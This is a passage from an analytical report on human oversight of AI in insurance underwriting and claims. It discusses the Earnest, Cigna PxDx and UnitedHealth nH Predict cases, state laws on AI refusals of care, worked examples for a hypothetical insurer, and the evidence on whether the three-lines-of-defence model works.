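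The insurer also needs to know who belongs to which group. New York does not expect it to collect more data, only to use what it has or can reasonably infer. The letter mentions, but does not endorse, a method that estimates ethnicity from surnames and addresses. New York's approach is practical, but it means that an insurer with no way to infer whether applicants are disabled need not run the numerical test for disability. An EU insurer would need its data protection officer's advice before estimating ethnicity, because the estimates would probably count as sensitive data.

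The board is ultimately responsible for oversight. It can delegate the management of AI to a committee or senior managers, but must receive enough information to oversee them. Internal audit should check, among other things, that validation happens on time and that reports to the board show clearly enough whether managers are staying within the agreed limits. Insurers cannot rely solely on a vendor's assurance that its model complies, or use the vendor's trade secrets to justify giving a rejected customer a vague explanation.

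The letter does not bind the imaginary EU insurer, but the three steps would suit its life model well. Their main weakness is that the insurer judges its own reasons. An actuary who helped choose a variable can usually think of a legitimate purpose for it, so someone else should decide at the second step.

### The Earnest settlement

A Massachusetts case shows what can happen without these controls. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations that its lending broke consumer-protection and fair-lending laws. No court ruled on the allegations, which appear in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office.

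Earnest's model used the average default rate of former students from the applicant's college. The state alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalized, and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. Case review misses this sort of problem because a loan officer reading one application sees only the name of a college and a plausible number beside it.

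Another rule automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. The state also alleged that Earnest sent rejected applicants inaccurate explanations, so they could not understand why they were refused. If a lender refuses people automatically and gives them the wrong reason, even a good appeals process will miss many of its mistakes.

Involving more people in lending decisions would not necessarily have helped. The state alleged that Earnest trained its models on arbitrary human decisions. If so, the models may have learned to repeat the staff's inconsistencies. The investigation also covered manual underwriting, and regulators alleged that the process for overriding the models lacked proper oversight, according to the National Law Review. A lender therefore needs to test its staff's decisions for bias before training a model on them, and to keep testing overrides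 afterwards.

Earnest agreed to stop using the college variable and the immigration rule, write policies on the responsible use of AI, set up a detailed governance structure and report regularly to the state. Under the division of functions described earlier, compliance should have questioned the immigration rule before launch, validators should have tested the college variable, and audit should have noticed that nobody had done either. It is unclear from the public statement which of these functions Earnest had, or whether anyone raised concerns internally.

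### Running the life-underwriting model

The imaginary insurer's life model predicts each applicant's risk of death as a percentage of the normal risk for someone of the same age. The chief underwriter proposes the thresholds, the actuarial function comments on them as part of its opinion on underwriting policy, and the life director approves them.

| Predicted risk | Applications a year | What happens |
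|---|---|---|
| Below 140% | 13,100 | The insurer offers standard terms automatically |
| 140% to 150% | 900 | The model recommends standard terms, and an underwriter checks |
| 150% to 400% | 4,400 | The model recommends a higher premium, and an underwriter decides |
| Above 400% | 1,600 | The model recommends refusal, and an underwriter decides |

The second row is a new safeguard. Brokers who earn commission may learn that an applicant at 151% pays more, and slightly understate the applicant's smoking or weight to get below 150%, much as the car-loan underwriters favoured loans just under 125%. The insurer should also count the applications on each side of 150% every month. An unusual cluster just below 150% would suggest that somebody is adjusting the answers.

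Underwriters now have 6,900 files a year. At an hour each, these take 6,900 of the 8,000 hours that five full-time underwriters work, leaving 1,100 for training, random checks of automatic acceptances and blind second reviews. If after a year the underwriters have found almost nothing wrong in the 900 extra files, the insurer can use that time for other work.

For each referred application, the underwriter reads the form and the medical reports and records the terms they would offer before the screen shows the model's recommendation and the passages behind it. Suppose the model predicts a risk of 210% for a woman of 46 because a report mentions suspected diabetes. The underwriter phones her doctor, learns that later tests were normal, offers standard terms, and records the reason as "suspected illness treated as confirmed". If the same reason appears 20 times in a month, the chief underwriter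 should ask the vendor to correct the model.

The head of compliance is responsible for the monthly group test, which data scientists run. They compare groups on both the model's recommendations and the underwriters' final terms. If men and women get similar recommendations but different final terms, the underwriters are the likely cause, and switching off the model would not help. Before anyone draws conclusions, the actuaries compare applicants of similar age and health to remove differences that illness explains.

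The insurer should decide in advance what result would lead it to halt the model. With about 833 men and 833 women a month, the standard error of the gap is roughly 2.2 percentage points. If the insurer halted the model whenever the gap exceeded twice that figure, it would halt a fair model by chance in about two years out of five. A better rule is to halt the model if the adjusted gap exceeds 6.7 points in one month, or 4.5 points in the same direction for two months running. Under this rule, the insurer would halt a fair model in only about one year in 25.

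Smaller groups need to be tested over a longer period. If a group makes up 3% of applicants, 50 of its members apply each month, and chance alone could plausibly produce a gap of 13 points. With 12 months of data, the gap chance could produce falls to about 4 points. The monthly test should also include the past year's total for each small group.

Suppose the vendor's update with the prostate-test error takes effect in March. After the actuaries' adjustment, the gap between men and women is 5 points in March and 5.5 in April. The head of compliance reports the result to the chief underwriter, who has to halt the model. The chief risk officer halts it if the chief underwriter does not.

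The insurer returns to the previous version of the model, which its contract with the vendor lets it keep. Without any model, it would need more than 12 underwriters to read all 20,000 applications a year.

The insurer also has to help the customers it has already treated unfairly. A gap of about 5 points over two months means the model probably recommended worse terms for almost 90 men without good reason. The group test cannot identify them, so underwriters have to reopen the files of all the roughly 550 men for whom the model recommended a higher premium or refusal in March and April. The chief underwriter should not install the corrected update until the validators have run it on those same applications and found that the unexplained gap has gone.

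## Human oversight in claims handling

A claimant with a damaged car or a hospital bill has to deal with the insurer that already covers them and often needs the money soon, whereas someone who dislikes a life insurer's terms can apply elsewhere. The claim also passes through several steps before anyone decides it, and an AI may act at each one.

### From notification to appeal

| Step | What AI may do | What a reviewer needs to see |
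|---|---|---|
| Notification | Extract the facts from a form or phone call | The customer's own words |
| Triage | Choose who handles the claim, or send it straight to payment | The reason for the route, and anything the model could not read |
| Fraud flag | Score how suspicious the claim looks | The facts behind the score, with their sources and dates |
| Valuation | Estimate the repair cost or the car's value | Photographs, the garage's estimate and the prices of similar cars |
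| Payment or refusal | Propose an amount or an exclusion, and draft the letter | The policy wording and the evidence on both sides |
| Appeal | Summarise the complaint and suggest a reply | The whole file, including what the model first recommended |

Early mistakes are the most dangerous because every later step builds on them. Suppose a claimant writes on the claim form, "My car was parked outside my daughter's house when a van hit it." The model records the daughter as the driver. She is 19, and the policy excludes drivers under 25. The handler sees her age next to the exclusion and refuses the claim, which would be correct if she had been driving. The handler could have caught the error by reading that sentence on the original form.

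A fraud score without reasons causes a similar problem. An investigator can do little with a score of 87 out of 100, but can quickly check a note that the same photograph appeared in another claim in May.

The person reviewing an appeal should have taken no part in the refusal, and should read the customer's evidence before the model's summary of it.

### Why appeals are a poor measure of error

A wrongly refused claim looks the same as a rightly refused one in the insurer's records, so the insurer usually learns of the mistake only if the customer complains. Customers who appeal are not a random sample of those refused, so the share of appeals that succeed may differ from the error rate across all refusals.

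Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that insurers refused 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance in 2023 under Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US public health insurance for older people. Patients appealed about 12% of these refusals, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. At 80%, insurers reversed about 307,000 refusals, or just under 10% of the total. The appeals data can only place the error rate between about 10%, if every refusal that nobody appealed was right, and about 98%, if all of those were wrong.

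Even the 10% assumes that each successful appeal corrected a mistake, but some succeed because a doctor sends a record the insurer hadn't seen. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which pushes the success rate up. But very ill patients may lack the energy to appeal, even with strong cases. The rate can also change without any change to the model. If an insurer makes its appeal form longer and only people with excellent cases finish it, a larger share of appeals will succeed.

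### Cigna's PxDx system

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, was refusing certain claims in bulk. Its system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), checks claims against a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each illness. It marks claims that don't match for refusal and sends them to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees said that these doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took 10 seconds.

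According to Cigna's internal documents, its doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

In one case, Cigna refused to cover a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. It said the test was not medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer sided with him seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal.

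Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, that it was incorrect to say its doctors reject claims without examining them, and that the reviews happen after treatment and so do not deny anyone care. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". A matching list is much simpler than a machine-learning model, but a doctor who signs refusals without reading them provides as little oversight of one as of the other.

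Patients filed the lawsuit in California in July 2023, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California later allowed part of it to proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). At that stage a judge generally assumes the allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so the order did not establish how Cigna's doctors worked. Cigna argued that it had kept its promise that a medical director would judge medical necessity, because medical directors used the system. Judge Dale Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

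The judge looked at evidence on one factual question and agreed with Cigna that the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx. The other three plaintiffs could continue to argue that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members. The judge dismissed all six plaintiffs' legal claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money, but he allowed them to try again.

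By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to seek to represent a wider class of patients, with the last brief due in March 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. Neither court has yet decided whether Cigna's reviews were lawful.

Cigna's doctors also had little time for their other work. A later ProPublica report describes dashboards from early 2022 that listed four minutes for a decision on whether to approve care in advance. Debby Day, a former medical director, recalled colleagues telling her they could not do the job well in that time.

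### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The case against UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, concerns a model whose predictions staff allegedly had to follow. The model, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with about six million others. A company called naviHealth began using it for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage members in July 2019, and UnitedHealth bought naviHealth the following year.

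Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, then ended his cover because of the model's prediction. His family paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. His estate and other patients sued in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth had used the model in place of doctors to refuse care.

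The complaint alleges that about 90% of appeals against these refusals succeeded, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The "90% error rate" quoted in social media posts comes from the lawsuit and covers only refusals that patients challenged. At the alleged rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, leaving it unknown whether the other 9,980 refusals were correct.

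The evidence about staff targets may be more damaging. Potter writes that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the model's prediction, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average across a caseload, an employee who extended one patient's stay would have to shorten another's to meet it.

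According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physiotherapists, can approve care but not refuse it, and they pass doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who examine each patient's information and decide. UnitedHealth describes nH Predict as a tool for planning care and denies that it makes coverage decisions.

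Both accounts could be partly true. Even if a doctor decides every refusal, the coordinators choose which cases reach the doctor, and a coordinator with a target to meet may refer more of them.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. He let the contract claims continue because UnitedHealth's plan documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) then required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the purpose of the nH Predict model, the pay and discipline of care coordinators, and the work of its internal AI Review Board. UnitedHealth did not have to hand over the source code and data. The order did not settle whether nH Predict had determined anyone's coverage.

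The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing is suspicious, but naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived along with the model, so it's unclear which of them caused the increase.

In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class, and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The plaintiffs oppose UnitedHealth's attempt to add a late defence about insurance premiums (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit.

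### Who could have caught the problems

Cigna's managers already had monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases each doctor handled. One doctor refused about 60,000 claims in a month, which leaves less than 10 seconds per claim even if she spent all of a 160-hour working month on them. An internal auditor could have quickly made this calculation and then asked to see the files she had read.

Compliance could have checked the process against the plan documents, which promised that a medical director would decide. But a former executive told ProPublica that Cigna's staff had worried about a "legal gray zone", and that the legal department had approved the idea. Legal approval doesn't show how a system works in practice, so once it was running, compliance should have asked a doctor from outside the programme to decide a random sample of refused claims again.

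The actuaries would have seen Cigna's costs fall as it refused the kinds of claims it had previously paid. They may well have welcomed the drop, as they might in the water-damage case, unless someone told them to ask why it had happened.

At UnitedHealth, the validators should have checked how well nH Predict worked for patients unlike most of those in its database, such as a 91-year-old with two fractures. But even an accurate model would not have solved the problem if the allegations about staff targets are true. Compliance needed to review those targets too, because a coordinator who risks discipline for disagreeing with a prediction has no real authority to disagree. The AI Review Board's records may show whether it reviewed the targets or only the model.

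### State laws on refusing care

California already allowed only a licensed doctor or other competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, explicitly bars AI tools from refusing, delaying or changing care on those grounds. Insurers can still use AI in their reviews, but the tool must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances and may not rely solely on group data. The limit on group data addresses the main complaint about nH Predict.

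Other states have passed similar laws with different wording.

| State | In force since | Main rule for health insurers |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2025 | Only a licensed clinician may decide that care is not medically necessary |
| Texas | September 2025 | An automated system may not make such a refusal, even in part |
| Maryland | October 2025 | AI may not refuse care, and insurers must report whether they used it in refusals |
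| Arizona | July 2026 | A medical director must review each refusal individually and use independent judgment |

Arizona's wording most directly addresses what Cigna's doctors allegedly did, because someone who signs 50 refusals in 10 seconds has not reviewed any of them individually. California's law sets no minimum review time. Judge Drozd wrote that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a claim allegedly cannot oversee the algorithm, but he was applying the older California rule to unproven allegations.

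These laws also leave out many patients. State insurance law generally can't regulate health plans in which the employer pays workers' medical costs itself and hires an insurer only to process the claims. Most US workers with health cover through their jobs are in such plans. SB 1120 also wouldn't have helped Gene Lokken if he had lived in California, because federal law governs Medicare Advantage. Federal rules have, however, required Medicare Advantage insurers to consider each patient's circumstances since 2024. None of the four laws covers motor or home claims.

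Levy (2026) reports in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* that states have kept legislating even though President Trump warned them not to regulate AI and Congress has stalled.

### Connecticut's proposal

Connecticut is considering AI rules that extend beyond health insurance. In December 2026 it proposed rules that would require ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, and would require insurers to have a way to halt unauthorised AI actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*).

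Connecticut has been tightening its approach to AI in insurance. Its 2024 bulletin listed documents that examiners might request from insurers (Connecticut Insurance Department, 2024) and added an annual certification to the national model text (Day Pitney, 2024, *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin*). In 2025, a state senator responded to the Cigna investigation by proposing to ban health insurers from using AI to determine patients' care (Villalonga-Vivoni, 2025, *CT bill would prohibit AI use by health insurers*). In September 2026, the state announced AI rules for its employees' health plans (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*). The rules also cover the state's Partnership Plan, and the plans together have more than 270,000 members (Udoma, 2026, *CT regulates the use of AI in state health plans*).

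Ongoing testing would be better than an annual certificate, because a vendor can change a model the week after an executive signs it. Having a way to halt AI matters most for agents, which insurers and vendors began trying out in early 2025, according to Fenwick's *Tracking the Evolution of AI Insurance Regulation*.

But a control on unauthorised actions would not have stopped PxDx, because Cigna had authorised everything the system did. Testing could have exposed the problem, but only if the testers had opened patients' files. If they had tested only whether the software applied the list correctly, they would have found no fault.

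### Insurers' objections on cost and delay

Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing every refusal by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more doctors. He argued that the list blocks unneeded or even harmful care, and that everyone gains when medical costs fall. His objection is serious, because at the 2022 rate Cigna's doctors would sign 1.8 million PxDx refusals a year. Spending even five minutes on each would take 150,000 hours, the work of about 94 full-time doctors.

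In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, and estimated that it would refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Former executives said that a normal refusal, in which a nurse and a doctor read the claim, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. These figures suggest that the refusals saved money only because nobody read the files.

Cigna could instead have kept paying for the test, as it did before 2014, and investigated doctors who ordered it unusually often. It could also have asked the patient's doctor for a missing diagnosis before refusing the claim. Automatic refusals are easier to defend when they depend on a fact that anyone can check, such as whether an invoice is a duplicate. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public insurance programmes, automatically block wrongly coded claims, but not claims they consider medically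 unnecessary.

Delay is a stronger objection when patients are waiting for treatment. If too few doctors are available, even requests they would eventually approve have to wait. The California rule reduces this problem because it restricts only decisions against the patient, so an insurer can still let software approve a scan in seconds. PxDx reviews happened after treatment, so a slower review would have delayed a payment but not anyone's care.

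### Results from motor and property claims

There is much less evidence on motor and home claims. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation*, a study in the journal of the US insurance commissioners' association, summarises the association's surveys of motor, home, life and health insurers. In the motor survey, published in 2022, 88% of insurers said they used AI, planned to use it or were exploring it. That figure does not measure the AI's accuracy. No regulator or research team appears to have published the share of a motor model's errors that claims handlers catch, so an insurer has to measure this with its own seeded-error tests.

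The best regulatory evidence of harm in motor claims concerns valuation practices, not AI. In 2025 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority announced that insurers would pay about £200 million to some 270,000 drivers because they had paid too little for stolen or written-off cars, partly by deducting money for assumed wear or earlier damage. The average shortfall was about £740, which many drivers would not have noticed without an independent valuation. A valuation model trained on the original payouts would reproduce the same deductions.

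### Running the motor-claims model

Suppose the hypothetical insurer refuses 4,800 of its 120,000 motor claims a year. The model can suggest that an exclusion applies, but only the following people can refuse a claim or reverse a refusal.

| Decision | Who may make it |
|---|---|
| Refuse a claim of up to €5,000 | A trained claims handler |
| Refuse a larger claim | A claims handler and a team leader, who each read the file |
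| Refuse any claim for fraud | A senior handler from outside the investigation unit, after reading the investigator's report |
| Reverse a refusal | A complaints handler, without needing the first handler's agreement |

For each refusal, the handler records the policy clause, the fact that triggers it, the document that proves the fact and any evidence against it. The system adds the model's recommendation and version number. In the parked-car case, the handler would need a document proving that the daughter was driving. The obvious one to check is the claim form, but her father had written there that the car was parked.

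The letter to the customer sets out in plain language the clause, the fact and the evidence behind the decision, and explains how to complain. A customer who reads "your daughter was driving" can correct this at once if it is wrong, which he could not do if he were told only that "your claim falls outside the terms of your policy".

Some cases also go to compliance:

- The customer alleges discrimination.
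- The refusal relies on health data or other sensitive information, in which case compliance also consults the data protection officer.
- The insurer wants to report the customer to the police or a shared fraud database.
- Complaints handlers reverse three refusals in a month that relied on the same reason.

Compliance decides whether the insurer's practice is lawful but doesn't settle these claims. It can order the head of motor claims to stop using a particular reason for refusal while it investigates.

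When a complaints handler reverses a refusal, they record whether the model misread something, the claims handler misjudged the case, the policy was unclear or the customer supplied new evidence. If the model was at fault, the complaint reaches the head of motor claims, who owns the model, within two working days. Without this step, the complaints team could correct the same error for individual customers for years without anyone fixing the model.

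After the parked-car complaint, the head of motor claims asks the data scientists to find every refusal since the last update in which the recorded driver was not the policyholder. They find 90. Handlers reread these files in about 30 hours, at 20 minutes each, and find that the model named the wrong driver in 11. The insurer pays those customers without waiting for them to complain. The validators add these 11 claims and the parked-car claim to the tests they run before any future update, and the head of motor claims can't close the case until the corrected model passes.

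This process still depends on somebody complaining first. Suppose 288 of the 4,800 customers complain and the insurer reverses 144 refusals, or half. To learn about the other 4,512, the claims quality manager asks experienced handlers from another team to reassess a random sample of 400 of these claims over the year, without seeing the model's recommendation or the first handler's decision. This takes about 133 hours. They find that 32, or 8%, were wrongly refused, which suggests about 360 wrong refusals among customers who never complained. With a sample of this size, the true number could plausibly be between 240 and 480.

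If the complaints handlers judged their cases correctly, the insurer wrongly refused about 500 claims, or 10.5% of the total. The 50% success rate of complaints is far higher than the share of refusals that were wrong, and the 144 reversals corrected less than a third of the mistakes. The claims director needs the estimate from the random sample to decide whether handlers have enough time for each file. The actuaries need it too, because paying the roughly 360 customers whose wrong refusals were not reversed would cost about €900,000 a year, at the insurer's average of €2,500 a claim.

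## Evidence on whether the three lines of defence work

The imaginary insurer depends on its control functions to notice what the claims and underwriting departments miss. Experiments have measured how often a single reviewer at a screen misses an error. Researchers know much less about whether a structure of business units, control functions and auditors misses fewer.

Most of the evidence covers only whether the three lines exist, not whether the second line changes any decisions or whether customers suffer fewer errors. An insurer can have the structure and gain little from it. For example, it may hire a head of validation and a team who approve every model they receive. Or the team may send half the models back for better documentation, while customers are still wrongly refused because of errors in those models.

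### Risk functions and bank losses

The best-known study, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), covers banking before the spread of AI. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli examined just over 70 large US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, between 1995 and 2010. They used public filings to build an index of how strong and independent each company's risk-management function was. A company scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive and among the best paid, and if the board's risk committee was experienced and met often. The index also compared the risk officer's pay with the chief executive's. Pay is a crude measure of influence, but a risk officer who earns a small fraction of what the head of trading earns will probably struggle to stop a trade.

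Companies that scored well before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it. Over the whole period, companies with a higher score in one year tended to have lower "tail risk" in the next, meaning that their shares fell less on their worst trading days.

This doesn't prove that the risk function caused the difference. A cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, and the officer would then get credit for the board's caution. Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by comparing each company with itself over time, but a board can also become more cautious. The study also measured losses to the bank and its shareholders, so a bank that wrongly refuses thousands of good borrowers could look very safe.

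In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin studied 157 large US banks over the same years and found that those with chief risk officers made more use of new, complex derivatives. One of their explanations is that trading managers policed themselves less once somebody else was in charge of risk.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Pernell and colleagues studied the appointment of a risk officer, whereas Ellul and Yerramilli also measured the officer's standing. Appointing a risk officer without much power may be worse than appointing none if it makes everyone else less careful. The same could happen with AI if the head of motor claims stops worrying about payment errors because the insurer now has validators.

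Internal audit has its own small literature. In 2020 Joseph Carcello and colleagues published a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, which compared audited and unaudited units of the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a larger fall in risk. That is mildly encouraging, but managers may feel safer after an audit even if nothing has changed.

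### What critics say about the model

In 2013 the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, whose work led to the personal accountability regime described earlier, concluded that the three lines had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that banks had blurred responsibilities, that much of the work had become box-ticking, and that staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the status to challenge the people making money. At HBOS, for example, which had to be rescued in 2008, the central risk function ranked well below the lending divisions it was supposed to control.

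Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto made a more detailed criticism in *The "Four Lines of Defence Model" for Financial Institutions* (2015), a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, which trains financial supervisors. They identified four weaknesses:

- Firms reward first-line staff for profits more than for avoiding risks.
- Second-line staff work too closely with the business and may adopt its attitude to risk.
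- They often lack the expertise to challenge it.
- Internal audit depends on individual auditors' knowledge and judgment, which may not be good enough.

Several of these problems combined at JPMorgan Chase, which had all three lines of defence. In January 2012 the bank's Chief Investment Office adopted a new model for measuring the risk of its derivatives trades, and the measured risk fell by about half. The bank's model reviewers had approved the model. JPMorgan's own investigation later found that staff copied and pasted data into the model's spreadsheets, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved the result. A competent person with a calculator could have found that error. The investigation also found signs that the reviewers had hurried because the business was pressing for approval. The bank lost about $6 billion on the trades that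 year.

Arndorfer and Minto proposed that supervisors and external auditors form a fourth line of defence, working closely with internal audit. This would help if internal auditors lacked expertise or feared their own executives, but it would do less to stop validators from rushing their work.

In *Three Lines of Defence* (2018), Howard Davies, a former head of the UK's financial regulator, and Maria Zhivitskaya reported the common complaint that when several people are in charge, nobody is. They described the effectiveness of the three-lines model as untested. Zhivitskaya had also pointed out in 2015 that second-line staff may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. This matters for AI because, if the data scientists select the test cases and the claims department builds the dashboard, the validators could work carefully for years from misleading information.

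### The case for keeping it

Davies and Zhivitskaya considered the three lines model more carefully worked out than any alternative and did not want to abolish it. They also doubted that extra lines would help. With five lines instead of three, each group has even more reason to assume that someone else has checked.

Defenders also argue, fairly, that public failures are a biased sample. Outsiders hear about JPMorgan's spreadsheet but not about the bad models that other banks' validators stopped before launch. But defenders often add that a firm that failed had implemented the three lines badly. If they say this after every failure, no failure could ever count against the three lines. They need to say beforehand what good implementation would look like, in terms an auditor could check.

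The strongest argument for the model is that people who built a system, or whose bonuses depend on launching it, should not be the only ones who test it. Hardly any critics dispute this. The case for several layers of checking is less certain, because it depends on whether each layer catches problems that the others miss.

Suppose a model has 100 flaws and each line of defence misses 40 of them. If the lines miss flaws independently, all three together will miss only about 6, since 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 is 0.064. Now suppose no line can detect 20 of the flaws because all three rely on the same faulty data, and each line misses a quarter of the other 80. Each line still misses 40 flaws, but together they miss about 21, including all 20 hidden ones. In this second case, the third line catches only about 4 flaws that the first two miss. An insurer in this position would gain more by giving its validators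 their own access to the claims files.

### Schuett's review and the missing research

In 2023 Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, reviewed the evidence on the three lines to see whether AI developers such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind should adopt them. He found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk, although it is widely used. In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal audit professionals, 75% said their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the share among financial institutions was 96%.

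He offered several reasons for the gap. Researchers can't easily randomly assign which companies have a compliance department. Firms also implement the model so differently that they are hard to compare, and scholars have more incentive to study its effect on profits. The model's popularity is weak evidence that it works, since firms may keep it out of habit or because supervisors expect it.

Schuett still thought the model could help AI developers find and close gaps in risk coverage, manage risk better and give their boards a way to oversee management. These arguments are stronger for a young technology company than for a bank, because a company with no second line could gain a lot by creating one, whereas most banks and insurers have had one for years. Banks and insurers can learn more from his view that the results depend mostly on how a firm implements the model. No later study seems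 to have measured whether firms with a stronger second line make fewer AI errors that affect customers.

### What supervisors have found

Supervisors have surveyed firms about AI several times, mostly asking what they have in place. The 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA covered 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024) reports that 84% had a person accountable for their AI framework and over half had nine or more governance components, such as policies and controls. Most also reported three or more accountable people or bodies.

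These results are good by the standards of a checklist, but Finextra notes that nearly half of the firms using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it. A firm can have nine controls and three accountable bodies and still have nobody who can explain its credit model. Dividing accountability among three bodies may also make it harder to establish who was responsible for understanding the model.

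The weak point in the 2026 survey is software from outside suppliers. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that 53% of the most important systems involved third-party AI, up from 35% in 2024.

| 2026 survey finding | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Have deep knowledge of the AI they built themselves | 77% |
| Have deep knowledge of third-party AI | 24% |
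| Rely on vendors' assurances and contracts for third-party AI | 81% |
| Find it hard to apply model-risk principles to vendors' models | 54% |
| Find it hard to oversee systems that third parties provide or influence | 49% |

These figures come closer to measuring challenge than a count of policies does, because second-line staff can do little to challenge a model they don't understand. They probably overstate how well firms are doing, since firms were reporting on themselves to their regulators. According to DIGIT, the regulators warned against comparing the figures directly with those from earlier years, because the respondents and the scope had changed.

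Firms rated about 7% of their AI systems as highly material in 2026, down from 16% in 2024, although the number of such systems rose. The most likely explanation is that firms added many minor tools. But systems with low ratings also get fewer checks, so someone outside the business should review a sample of them.

A smaller exercise points to the same problem with vendors. The FCA engaged with around 140 firms during 2025 and called it a "challenge" for them to judge whether suppliers' use of AI fits the firms' own risk frameworks, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026). UK regulators now have powers to oversee some suppliers directly. The Treasury has designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, and oversight was due to start in July 2026. Wraight notes that this oversight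 concerns resilience. It adds a kind of fourth line of defence against cloud failures, but regulators will not use it to test whether a vendor's underwriting model treats diabetics correctly.

Australia's conduct regulator, ASIC, published a more detailed review, *Beware the Gap*, in October 2024. It covered 23 licensed firms in banking, credit, insurance and financial advice, and 624 uses of AI that were running or in development. Nearly half of the firms had no policy that considered fairness or bias towards consumers. One firm used a third-party model to score credit risk and could not explain how particular variables affected an applicant's score. ASIC worried that governance would fall further behind as firms adopted more complex systems. The sample was small, and a firm with a fairness policy could still treat customers unfairly, but ASIC examined individual uses of AI as well as general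 policies.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, reviewed a selection of banks in mid-2024 and described their practices that December in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*. Banks had set up forums that brought different functions together, compiled inventories of their AI, ranked systems by risk and required independent validation of the riskier ones. The paper is useful for designing such controls, but it does not include figures on how many models the validators rejected, or on errors before and after the banks introduced the controls.

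### The FCA's findings of October 2026

The FCA's examples of good and poor practice, published on 19 October 2026, draw on a wider range of sources: its supervisory work, its contact with industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test systems with the regulator's support. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), an account by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists three areas of focus: governance and accountability, operational resilience, and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers.

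News coverage made the findings sound severe. Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, carried a media alert that summarised them as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, highlighted the risk of depending too much on suppliers, which fits the survey. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warnings that enforcement could follow because the FCA had detected failings at more than 200 firms.

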